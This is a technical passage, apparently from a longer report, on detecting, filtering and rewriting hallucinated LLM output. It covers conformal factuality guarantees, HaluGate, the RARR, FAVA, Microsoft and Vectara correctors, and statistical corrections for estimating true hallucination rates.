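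The probes check factuality rather than faithfulness, so it isn't clear how well they would work in a support chatbot. They also miss errors in which the names are real but the relationship between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues mention earlier work by CH-Wang and colleagues, who trained token-level probes to find text that doesn't match a source document.

### Conformal factuality

None of these thresholds comes with a promise about the answers that remain. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can give one, and Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to deleting claims. It works as follows:

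1. An LLM splits each answer in a calibration set into claims, and people label each claim true or false.
2. A detector scores each claim, with higher scores for claims more likely to be true.
3. For each answer, the program notes the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if every claim is true. A threshold at or above this number would delete all the false claims in that answer.
4. The program sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and uses the k-th one as the threshold.
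5. In each new answer, the program deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold, and an LLM joins the rest into readable text.

If n is the number of calibration answers and α is the share of answers that may still contain a false claim, then

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose a shop has nine calibration answers, and their highest-scoring false claims have the scores 0, 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.85. It wants 80% of its answers to be free of false claims, so α is 0.2 and k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth number is 0.62. In the kettle answer, suppose the full refund scores 0.95, the refund to the original card 0.58 and the invented 30-day deadline 0.35. This is what the customer would see with different targets:

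| Target | k | Threshold | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.40 | Full refund, original card |
| 80% | 8 | 0.62 | Full refund |
| 90% | 9 | 0.85 | Full refund |
| 95% | 10 | None | None |

With an 80% target, the program deletes the false deadline but also the true statement about the card. A 95% target requires a tenth number, and the shop has only nine calibration answers, so the program has to delete everything. The shop would need at least 19 calibration answers for that target.

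The guarantee is that

P(no false claim survives) ≥ 1 − α.

The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, whose score is unknown. If the new question comes from the same pool as the calibration questions, that score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the threshold of 0.62 deletes every false claim.

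The guarantee would hold even if the detector's scores were random, but the threshold would then be so high that few claims would survive. The argument also works if people label claims as supported or unsupported by a source instead of true or false, so developers can use it for faithfulness. It assumes that the LLM in the last step adds no claims of its own.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, which again answered from memory. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim. They labelled 50 answers from each of three datasets themselves, because they had found many errors in earlier crowdworkers' labels. For biographies, deleting roughly half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. For questions from Google users, deleting a quarter of the claims raised it by about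 15 percentage points. For maths problems, a similar gain required deleting only a tenth of the claims.

A biography can still be useful after half of its claims are deleted. GPT-4 described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a political activist and historian who belonged to the National Liberal Party and campaigned for his region's union with Romania. The filtered version kept only his dates and his description as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia. Most of the filtered biographies lost about half of their claims, so the method wasn't reaching its target simply by deleting everything in the difficult ones.

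### What the guarantee doesn't promise

The guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the calibration set. For example, if 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard, a system could meet an 80% target with a success rate of 85% on the easy questions and 35% on the hard ones, without warning users who ask a hard one.

The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 25 calibration answers, the threshold's true success rate has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so an unlucky developer could easily end up at 70%. With 1,000 answers, the standard deviation is just over 1 point.

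In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) showed that the first problem occurs in practice. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people and used an LLM to check the claims against Wikipedia. With a single threshold for everyone, the biographies met the target on average but did worse for people whose Wikipedia pages got few views. Varying the threshold by topic fixed this, because it deleted more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

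Their other criticism was that too little text remains. On medical questions with a 90% target, only 24% of the claims were left. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by combining four scores and choosing the weights that kept the most claims, but an answer missing most of its claims is still a poor one.

They therefore propose fixing the amount of text instead of the guarantee. Their program aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the probability that none of the remaining claims is false. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly the whole answer, while the new method kept almost all of it with a 63% guarantee. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the actual success rates well. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the claims by comparing each one with a reference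 answer, and it may have made mistakes.

This is more informative than a single average, but it doesn't make the answer safer. A patient who reads that an answer has a 63% chance of containing no errors still doesn't know which sentence to doubt. For the biographies, where the scores were less reliable, Cherian and colleagues had to weaken the guarantee further and allow up to three false claims per biography.

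### Tests with a source and with shifted questions

In both of those studies, the language model had no documents to work from. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, not the TRIVIA+ team) gave the model a reference text that contained what it needed, and most of its detectors compared the claims with the same text. The study used biographies, questions from Google users and maths problems, and GPT-5-nano labelled the claims.

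Strict targets often left the answer empty, which the usual measure counts as a success because an empty answer contains no false claims. Suppose a program deletes all the text in half of its answers, and 80% of the rest are free of false claims. It meets a 90% target, but one in five of the non-empty answers contains a false claim. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers are non-empty, how many of those are free of false claims, and how often the remaining text is enough to answer the question. Published hallucination rates can leave out refusals in a similar way (discussed in a later section).

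The next test used calibration answers from a different chatbot. Chen and colleagues set the threshold on GPT-4's answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's study and applied it to answers by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of answers free of false claims fell below the target, most clearly at strict targets and on maths problems. A few entailment classifiers met the target, but they deleted many more true claims to do so, and they did less well with other chatbots.

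In the nine-answer example, the threshold of 0.62 works for 80% of answers because only two in ten have a false claim that scores higher. If the shop switches to a chatbot whose false claims sound more convincing, four in ten answers might have one above the threshold, and the success rate would drop to 60%. The program would not report the change, so the shop would have to label new answers to find out.

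In a harsher test, the researchers replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims with false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote the replacements and kept only those it judged the chatbot could plausibly have produced, so they were probably harder to spot than the planted errors in HaluEval. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of planted claims rose.

One possible fix is to add answers with planted errors to the calibration set. When the calibration set contained at least as large a share of these answers as the test set, the success rate returned to the target, but the threshold became much stricter and many more answers came out empty. With too few of them, the success rate stayed far below the target. A developer would have to guess in advance how bad the chatbot's answers might get, and would lose useful text by guessing too high.

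Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment classifier that compared each claim with the whole reference text did as well as LLM judges, or better. They estimate that it used less than a hundredth of the computing. Larger judges weren't reliably better than smaller ones. For example, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters preserved useful answers about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version.

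The same statistics can limit false alarms instead of missed errors. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, calibrate only on questions that the model answers correctly. With a single detector, the program flags a new answer if

(1 + number of calibration answers that look at least as suspicious) / (1 + number of calibration answers) ≤ α.

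With 99 good answers for calibration and α = 0.1, the method flags a new answer only if at most nine of the 99 look at least as suspicious. On average, it withholds at most 10% of good answers. Li and colleagues combine several detectors and use a stricter cutoff to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. The method suits a company whose main worry is losing good answers, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how many hallucinations get through.

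### HaluGate

In December 2025 vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models, released a detector called HaluGate for everyday traffic. HaluGate compares a chatbot's answer with the results of the tools the chatbot called. In the project's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built, and a tool returns the dates 1887 to 1889 and a height of 330 metres. The chatbot replies that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate processes such an exchange in three stages.

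First, a classifier reads the user's request and decides whether the answer needs checking, as it would for a question about Einstein's birthday but not for a request for a poem about autumn. If it does, a token-level detector modelled on LettuceDetect marks unsupported words in the answer, such as "1950" and "500 meters". Finally, an entailment model compares each marked span with the source and labels it a contradiction (high severity) or neutral (medium severity). If the model finds that the source supports the span, HaluGate drops the flag.

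The project reports these scores:

| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| Request classifier | 96.4% accuracy |
| Token-level detector alone | 59% F1 |
| Entailment model | Not reported |
| Rejected alternative: one model that marks and sorts spans | 21.7% F1 |

The token-level detector has an F1 of 59% and a precision of two thirds, which implies a sensitivity of about 53%. It therefore misses about 47% of the hallucinated text, and a third of its flags are false alarms. vLLM argues that the entailment model makes up for this. That model can remove false alarms, but it only checks text that the detector has flagged, so it can't find anything the detector missed. Even if it removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag, the F1 would rise only to about 69%. Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more hallucinated text but leave more false alarms for the entailment model to remove.

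The entailment model can also make mistakes. Suppose the refund policy said that the shop pays refunds within 30 days. The model might label the span "within 30 days" as supported, even though the chatbot had used it as the deadline for returning the kettle.

Mistakes by the request classifier matter too, because HaluGate doesn't check the answer if the classifier labels the request as not needing a check. The classifier was trained to separate quiz questions and search queries from story prompts and programming tasks. A request such as "Write a friendly reply to this customer about her refund" looks like a writing task, but the reply could easily contain an invented deadline.

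The developer chooses whether HaluGate blocks a flagged answer, adds a warning to it, attaches the details for other software to use, or just logs them. Because HaluGate grades severity, a developer could block answers that contain contradictions and only add a warning to those with just neutral spans. That would preserve more answers, but the invented 30-day deadline is a neutral span, so the customer would still see it.

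A full HaluGate check typically adds only 76 milliseconds, and 99% of checks take no more than 162 milliseconds. Long sources take longer to check. The token-level detector alone needs about 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens. In *vLLM Semantic Router*, which describes the larger system that includes HaluGate, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that 40% to 60% of requests can skip the check.

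Neither publication reports how accurate the three stages are together. Liu and colleagues measured speed and memory use, and wrote in June 2026 that tests of HaluGate's accuracy on standard benchmarks were still in preparation. Readers can't work out from the published scores how many hallucinated answers would remain if HaluGate blocked every answer it flagged, or how many good answers users would lose. The 59% F1 is for tokens. The detector may catch more than half of the hallucinated answers, because when an answer has several hallucinated passages, it needs to flag only one of them.

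## Experiments that rewrite unsupported text

Rewriting is meant to keep content that would be lost if the program deleted the flagged passage or withheld the whole answer. A language model edits the passage to match the source, and the detector checks the new version. If the detector flags the new version too, the program can try again, delete the passage or withhold the answer.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give an example of what rewriting can save. A chatbot writes of a suspect, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source mentions the possible sentence but not the date. Deleting the claim removes both the date and the possible sentence, while their rewriter produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

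But the editor can also leave the error in place, add a new one or make a correct sentence wrong, and many published tests of rewriting don't measure that damage.

### RARR and FAVA

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that later systems follow. Its program writes questions about a passage, searches the web for each one, and keeps the most relevant snippet. A language model then compares the answer in the passage with the answer in the snippet, and an editor changes the passage only if they disagree. For example, if the passage gives 45 minutes as the time between nostril switches during sleep and the snippet gives two hours, the editor replaces the number. The program rejects very large edits.

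They scored the results on attribution, the share of sentences that human raters found fully supported by the evidence, and on preservation:

preservation = intent × max(0, 1 − characters edited / original length),

where intent is 1 if the edit kept the passage's purpose and 0 if it didn't. They needed the second score because an editor could get 100% attribution by replacing the passage with any web page it had found. On factual answers by Google's PaLM model, RARR raised attribution from 35% to 43% with a preservation score of 83%. An older editor called EFEC reached 48% attribution but only 10% preservation, often by shrinking the passage to one sentence.

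RARR mistakenly changed the network of a 1980s police drama from NBC to MeTV because the snippet came from a channel that shows reruns. In another passage, it correctly changed the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left in the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. It also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence either way, so it might well have left the kettle answer's 30-day deadline alone.

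Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, trained an editor instead of prompting one. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors into about 35,000 passages, most of them based on Wikipedia, and trained a small Llama 2 model, FAVA, to mark and correct the errors. FAVA can replace a wrong name or relationship, and it deletes statements that no small edit could fix. The table shows how several editors changed the scores of biographies on FActScore, an automatic measure of how many claims Wikipedia supports.

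| Editor | ChatGPT's biographies | Alpaca-13B's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| ChatGPT, with retrieved documents | 62.7 | 43.9 |
| Llama 2, with retrieved documents | 58.7 | 48.6 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 |

All the prompted editors made ChatGPT's biographies less accurate, even when they had documents to work from. Today's models would probably do better, but an editor that improves a weak chatbot's answers can still make a stronger chatbot's answers worse.

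### Microsoft's service

The Microsoft service described earlier combines three detectors with a set of decision trees and sends flagged text to GPT-4 for rewriting. Wang and colleagues didn't want to rely on entity recognition alone because, in a small sample, only 5% of the errors that could be checked against the source involved a new name or other entity. On 1,400 summaries with human labels, the individual detectors did as follows:

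| Detector | Precision | Sensitivity | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 50% | 40% | not reported |
| Entailment | 54% | 59% | 1.2 s |
| Span detection | 61% | 67% | 1.3 s |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 66% | 7.9 s |

Span detection performed as well as GPT-4 and took a sixth of the time. The decision trees were trained on about 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled, so the combined detector repeats some of GPT-4's mistakes.

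With the longer of the two rewriting prompts, GPT-4 fixed 66% of hallucinations and used 587 tokens on average. With the shorter one, it edited only the flagged sentences and fixed 45% with 130 tokens. GPT-4 also judged whether the corrections had worked.

In a separate human check, the service flagged 25 of 630 bullet points from summaries. Fifteen of the flags were right, and the rewriter fixed ten of those fifteen points. The other ten flags were wrong, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether rewriting damaged those points, or how many errors remained among the 605 points that the service passed. With only 25 flags, the true precision could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

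In a month of real traffic, the service blocked 3.2% of outputs when it could only detect hallucinations and 0.58% when it could also rewrite them. Users therefore received about 26 more outputs per 1,000. The detection-only version already blocked everything the detector flagged, so adding a rewriter lowers the block rate but can't reduce the number of hallucinations that users see. It increases that number if some of the 26 restored outputs are still wrong. Quite a few may be, since GPT-4, which monitored the traffic, rated over half of the rewrites as successful, but not all.

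Most users didn't wait any longer. The median delay stayed at about a second, but the 98th percentile rose from 2.4 seconds to 7.1.

The Microsoft team set the detector to favour precision so that the product wouldn't block too many good outputs, and chose faster rewriting over a more thorough kind. They also found that human labels need checking. When they compared human annotators with GPT-4 on 20 outputs, the humans missed ten errors and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4 missed five errors and raised four false alarms.

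### Vectara's correction model

Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* presents an editing model that takes the source documents and the chatbot's answer and returns a corrected answer. It is designed to change only the hallucinated parts. The user's question isn't part of its input, which makes the model easy to add to an existing chatbot but means it can't check whether the edited answer still addresses the question.

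Vectara first tested it on summaries by 15 models from its public hallucination leaderboard. It then used two collections that it describes as containing artificial errors, FAVABENCH and NonFactS, and the summaries in RAGTruth's test set. (The description of FAVABENCH is odd. Mishra and colleagues built that benchmark from ordinary model answers and inserted errors only into FAVA's training data, so Vectara either used the training data or misdescribed the test.)

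The main measure was the share of answers that HHEM, Vectara's own detector, classified as faithful before and after correction. Vectara published these scores as charts. On the leaderboard summaries, the share rose most for models that started low and slightly for those that started high. On RAGTruth, it rose clearly for Mistral-7B and the Llama 2 models and stayed high for the GPT models.

Vectara compared the wording and meaning of each answer before and after editing to check for needless changes. The two versions were very similar for most models, which supports the claim that the edits are small. But a similarity score doesn't show whether an edit was good. An editor that changed nothing would get a perfect score while leaving every hallucination in place.

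Vectara also published some failures, all from summaries by Falcon-7B-Instruct, a model that often adds material from memory. In one, the source names the director, writer and cast of the film *Easy A* but doesn't describe the plot. Falcon wrote that a high school student whose boyfriend dumps her looks for a new one on a dating website. The corrector removed only the boyfriend, so the corrected summary still says the student "uses an online dating website to find a new love interest".

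The source for *Soul Food* lists only the film's producers, studio and year. Falcon's summary described three friends who meet for a dinner in memory of a fourth and share their favourite recipes. The corrector deleted the recipes but kept the dinner and the friends. In both cases, it removed only one of the invented details that made up almost the entire summary.

Vectara's explanation is that the model learned to make small changes rather than delete or add large pieces of text. This explanation is incomplete, because the model replaced nearly everything in the three other published examples. For the film *Poseidon*, it replaced an invented plot summary with the box-office figures from the source. Those three corrections are faithful, but a reader who wanted the plot wouldn't find them useful.

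A second check could have caught both failures, since the source supports almost nothing in either summary. Microsoft's service runs one. Vectara's staff told VentureBeat for *Beyond detection* that HHEM scores the answer, a score past the threshold activates the corrector, and the corrector edits the text and explains its changes. They didn't mention running HHEM again.

Using HHEM to score the corrections has a more basic problem. If HHEM misses a type of error, the full system doesn't correct it and the evaluation doesn't count it. On RAGTruth++, HHEM missed about three quarters of the hallucinated answers.

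Vectara's *HCMBench* improves on this. It is an open-source toolkit with four data sets (RAGTruth, FaithBench, FAVABENCH and Google's FACTS Grounding) and a baseline "corrector" that changes nothing. Vectara used it to test two versions of its corrector, scoring them by the majority vote of three detectors (HHEM, a MiniCheck model, and an LLM judge with the FACTS prompt). Both versions scored far above the baseline.

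With a majority vote, HHEM affects the result only when the other two detectors disagree. This limits the advantage of using the company's own detector but doesn't remove it. All three detectors may also miss the same subtle errors, and the vote doesn't measure how many correct statements the corrector deleted. Vectara reports no human check of the corrections in either test.

### Where "about 0.9%" comes from

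Vectara launched the corrector as a product on May 13, 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025) reported that the corrector had cut hallucination rates in companies' AI systems to about 0.9% in initial testing. The article attributes the number to Vectara and gives no details of the test.

Vectara (2025) makes a more limited claim in its press release, promising a hallucination rate of "less than 1%" for language models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. CIO Dive and VentureBeat repeated the size limit, but SiliconANGLE left it out. Taken literally, the limit excludes Falcon-7B-Instruct, the model that produced the published failures.

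In the press release, Vectara didn't say which documents it used, how many answers it tested or who or what evaluated them. The 0.9% figure plausibly comes from HHEM scores on leaderboard summaries, since that was the company's first test of the corrector, but this is a guess. If so, 0.9% would be the share of short summaries that HHEM still flagged after correction, and the true rate could be considerably higher. Vectara has since replaced the leaderboard's documents with a larger and harder set, so the figure may not hold for the company's current test. Nor is it a sound basis for predicting that a customer-service chatbot with this corrector would mislead fewer than one customer in a hundred.

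### What a test of rewriting has to measure

A convincing test needs an evaluator that played no part in finding or fixing the errors, with people checking at least a sample of its verdicts. It also has to measure how much correct content the program removed, and count the errors the program introduced separately from those it fixed. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also calls for separate counts, because a single total can hide many fixes and many new errors.

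Mulakkayala and colleagues come closer to this than Vectara did. They took 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged, split them into 7,926 claims and had a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters check each one. It rejected 3,014. They then compared three treatments of the rejected claims: deleting them, replacing them with a piece of the source, and rewriting them with a smaller Qwen model. Before accepting a new version, the program looked for numbers, dates and names that weren't in the source, and ran the claim check again. Three LLM judges then assessed the full answers:

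| Treatment | Text kept | Hallucinated, Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement from source | 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges put the treatments in the same order. Deletion removed the most hallucinations and the most text, and rewriting removed the least of both. Even the rewriting treatment deleted more than half of the rejected claims. Of the 3,014 rejected claims, 913 received an accepted rewrite, 459 were replaced with source text, and 1,642 were dropped.

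The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. Rewriting lowered the hallucination rate by 28 points with Qwen as the judge, 21 with Llama and less than 2 with Gemma. Qwen comes from the same model family as the claim checker and the rewriter. None of the judges is reliable here. Among the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean, Qwen flagged 74% as hallucinated and Gemma flagged nearly all.

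"Text kept" is also an imperfect measure. In one case, the program replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its overwhelming menu, and the new sentence counted as kept content.

The program also edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers. Deletion removed a quarter of their text, and rewriting removed a tenth. This happened because only 40% of the claims the checker rejected overlapped with a human-marked hallucination, although it caught 86% of those hallucinations. Some of these edits may have been improvements, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't have people check the edited answers, so they can't tell how many were.

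In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) compared RARR with Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), which also asks and answers questions before rewriting but whose prompt contains no examples of good edits. Twenty-five people rated ten corrected summaries from each method, giving RARR an average of 0.68 and CoVe 0.54. CoVe often added unrequested background. One of its corrections stated that a company founder had been arrested and, two sentences later, that there was no information about his arrest.

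Even when Vladika and colleagues gave both methods the original news article, the average probability that a corrected summary contradicted the human-written one was 18% to 19%, as estimated by an entailment model.

### When rewriting damages correct answers

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tracked individual claims through answering, checking and rewriting in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against European heart guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote rejected claims in up to three rounds. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, producing 1,920 final answers.

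The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker rejected in the first round, and a practising doctor confirmed the ones they considered hallucinated. Only 284, or 47%, were. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the rest followed another source or a different edition. Many were repeats of the same claim, and after grouping those, 59 distinct hallucinations and 75 distinct correct claims remained. Here is what the rewriter did to them:

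| Outcome | Hallucinated claims (59) | Correct claims flagged by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened but defensible | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The loop fixed 38 hallucinations but introduced 19 errors. Most of these errors occurred because the checker flagged a correct claim as wrong and the rewriter then changed it.

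Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, and that the rewriting loop cut hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten. Both figures are too favourable. The factor of ten compares 284 claims before rewriting with 32 answers after it. Those 32 answers contained 49 wrong claims, including 17 that rewriting had introduced, so the number of claims fell by closer to a factor of six.

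More importantly, the 49 include only claims that the checker still rejected at the end. When the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, five were wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong, with a 95% interval of 95 to 963. Even the low end of that interval is nearly twice the 49 errors in the headline result.

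Whether rewriting helps overall depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. If the error rate is p, and rewriting fixes a share f of wrong answers and spoils a share d of right ones, it lowers the error rate only when

p > d / (d + f).

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) had Phi-4-reasoning-plus revise its answers to 1,319 school maths problems without any new information. The model corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers but made 31 of its 1,220 right answers wrong. At those rates, revision helps only if more than 8.5% of the original answers are wrong. Only 7.5% were, so revision made the results slightly worse. The method in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), also tested without source documents, corrected 39% of wrong answers and made 4.5% of right ones wrong, so it helps only when the error rate is above about 10%. Many chatbots working from a source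 already hallucinate less often than that.

A detector helps by keeping the rewriter away from most of the correct answers, but false alarms still matter when hallucinations are rare. Take the detector from the theory section, with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.87. Suppose the rewriter fixes two thirds of the hallucinated answers it receives, as in Microsoft's human check, and spoils a fifth of the faithful ones, as the cardiology loop did with correct claims. These are the results for 1,000 answers at two starting rates:

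| What the program does | 10% hallucinated: shown / wrong | 3% hallucinated: shown / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shows everything | 1,000 / 100 | 1,000 / 30 |
| Rewrites flagged answers | 1,000 / 69 | 1,000 / 39 |
| Rewrites, checks again, withholds if still flagged | 940 / 29 | 958 / 12 |
| Withholds flagged answers | 802 / 19 | 850 / 6 |

Rewriting without a second check helps the weaker chatbot but harms the better one. With a second check, the program answers far more questions than it would by withholding answers, but it also gives a few more wrong answers.

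The third row is optimistic because it assumes that the second check makes independent mistakes. In practice, the rewriter works from the detector's feedback and writes text to satisfy it. Masimov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a second checker on the same claims. In 45% of the cases where rewriting did harm, GPT-5.4 wouldn't have flagged the original claim. Requiring both checkers to flag a claim before rewriting it would have prevented those harmful rewrites, but it would also have left some real hallucinations in place.

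A small model may add more contradictions than a stronger one when it rewrites text. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), several models were given their own explanations with the errors marked. All of them removed most of the contradictions they were shown, but Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, added new ones at about twice the rate of the others. None of the models clearly reduced the total number of contradictions once the new ones were counted.

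## How to estimate the true rate from a measured rate

If a detector flags 15% of a chatbot's answers in an evaluation, the measured rate is 15%. That figure includes faithful answers that the detector flagged by mistake and leaves out hallucinations that it missed. A developer who knows the detector's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can use them to estimate the true rate, which is the rate that careful human checking would find. The estimate is often imprecise, and the method doesn't work if the same detector has already filtered the answers.

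### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a share t of the answers is hallucinated, the detector catches a share Se of those and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the rest:

measured rate = Se × t + (1 − Sp)(1 − t).

Solving for t gives

true rate = (measured rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, and a detector with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.87 flagged 198. The formula converts the measured rate of 19.8% to the true rate of (0.198 − 0.13)/0.68, or 10%.

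Here is what the same detector would report at other true rates:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.0% | 14% |
| 10% | 19.8% | 59% |
| 3% | 15.0% | 84% |
| 1% | 13.7% | 94% |
| 0% | 13.0% | 100% |

When hallucinations are rare, there are so many faithful answers that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags. A company that cut its true rate from 3% to 1% would see its measured rate fall by only slightly more than one percentage point. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case from content moderation at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. If one view in 1,000 breaks a policy and the classifier wrongly flags one acceptable view in 1,000, about half of its flags are false, so they tune their classifier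 mainly to avoid false alarms. They report uncorrected rates until the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and then apply the correction.

This detector overstates the true rate whenever the true rate is below 41%, where false alarms and misses cancel out. Other detectors understate it. On the relabelled RAGTruth++ answers, Vectara's HHEM raised no false alarms but caught only 27% of the hallucinated answers, so the true rate was nearly four times the measured one.

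### When the corrected rate is negative

With the same sensitivity and specificity, a measured rate of 20% corrects to 10.3%, and 15% corrects to 2.9%. A measured rate of 10% corrects to −4.4%, which is impossible. The result is negative because 10% is below the rate of about 13% at which this detector should flag answers even if every one of them is faithful.

In a small evaluation, chance could explain the result, because a detector that flags 13% of answers on average will flag 10 or fewer out of 100 nearly a quarter of the time. In an evaluation of 10,000 answers, chance is not a plausible explanation, so the detector's specificity on these answers must be at least about 0.90 rather than 0.87.

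The negative number shows only that the assumed error rates don't fit the data well enough to estimate such a low rate. Rounding it up to zero and reporting that the chatbot doesn't hallucinate would be a mistake. If the specificity on these answers is really 0.95, a measured rate of 10% means that 6.6% of them are hallucinated.

Ravikumar (2026) ran into this problem in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which measured how often four language models recommended items that weren't in a given catalogue. An LLM judge looked for each title in the catalogue. For a catalogue of films, the measured rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, and three of the four were negative after correction. Ravikumar attributes this to having only three hallucinated titles among the human-checked films. But the published error rates imply that the judge also wrongly rejected one of the 40 real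 films in that check. That is a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four measured rates, so this one mistake was enough to make the corrected rates negative. The judge's real false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 13%.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of answers with both a detector verdict and a human label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for errors in these estimates as well as in the measured rate. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin of error is

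1.96 × √[m(1 − m)/n + t² × Se(1 − Se)/n_h + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n_f] / (Se + Sp − 1),

where m is the measured rate in n answers, t is the corrected rate, and the calibration sample has n_h hallucinated and n_f faithful answers. (Lee and colleagues treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity used here.)

Suppose the detector flags 19.8% of 10,000 answers, and the calibration sample has 100 hallucinated and 100 faithful answers. The corrected rate is 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Running the detector on a million answers would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity on just 100 faithful answers.

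Changing the mix of hallucinated and faithful answers in the calibration set reduces the margin somewhat. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of each kind first, then choosing the rest according to the detector's error rates and the measured rate. In this example, following their rule would mean using 46 hallucinated and 154 faithful answers, which reduces the margin to about 7 points. In their simulations with 200 calibration answers, their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the measured rate alone almost never did.

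A simpler option is to ignore the detector and have people check 200 randomly chosen answers, which would give a margin of error of about 4 points. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the detector is worth using. From that formula, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 93% for the corrected estimate to beat human checking alone at a true rate of 10%. At a true rate of 2.4%, they have to be about 98%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough at any true rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

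### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two kinds of data without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and the developer calculates the detector's hallucination rate on that sample minus the human-labeled rate. The developer then subtracts this difference from the detector's rate on the remaining answers to estimate the true rate.

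In the first section's invented example, people found hallucinations in 20 of 200 answers, and the detector flagged 34. The detector's rate is 17% and the human rate is 10%, so the detector overstates the rate by 7 points. If it flags 18% of another 10,000 answers from the same chatbot, the PPI estimate is 18 − 7 = 11%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the detector less weight if it is less reliable:

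estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (detector's rate elsewhere − detector's rate in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. The best value in this example is about 0.44. These are the results of each method:

| Method | Estimated true rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10.0% | ± 4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 11.4% | ± 6.3 points |
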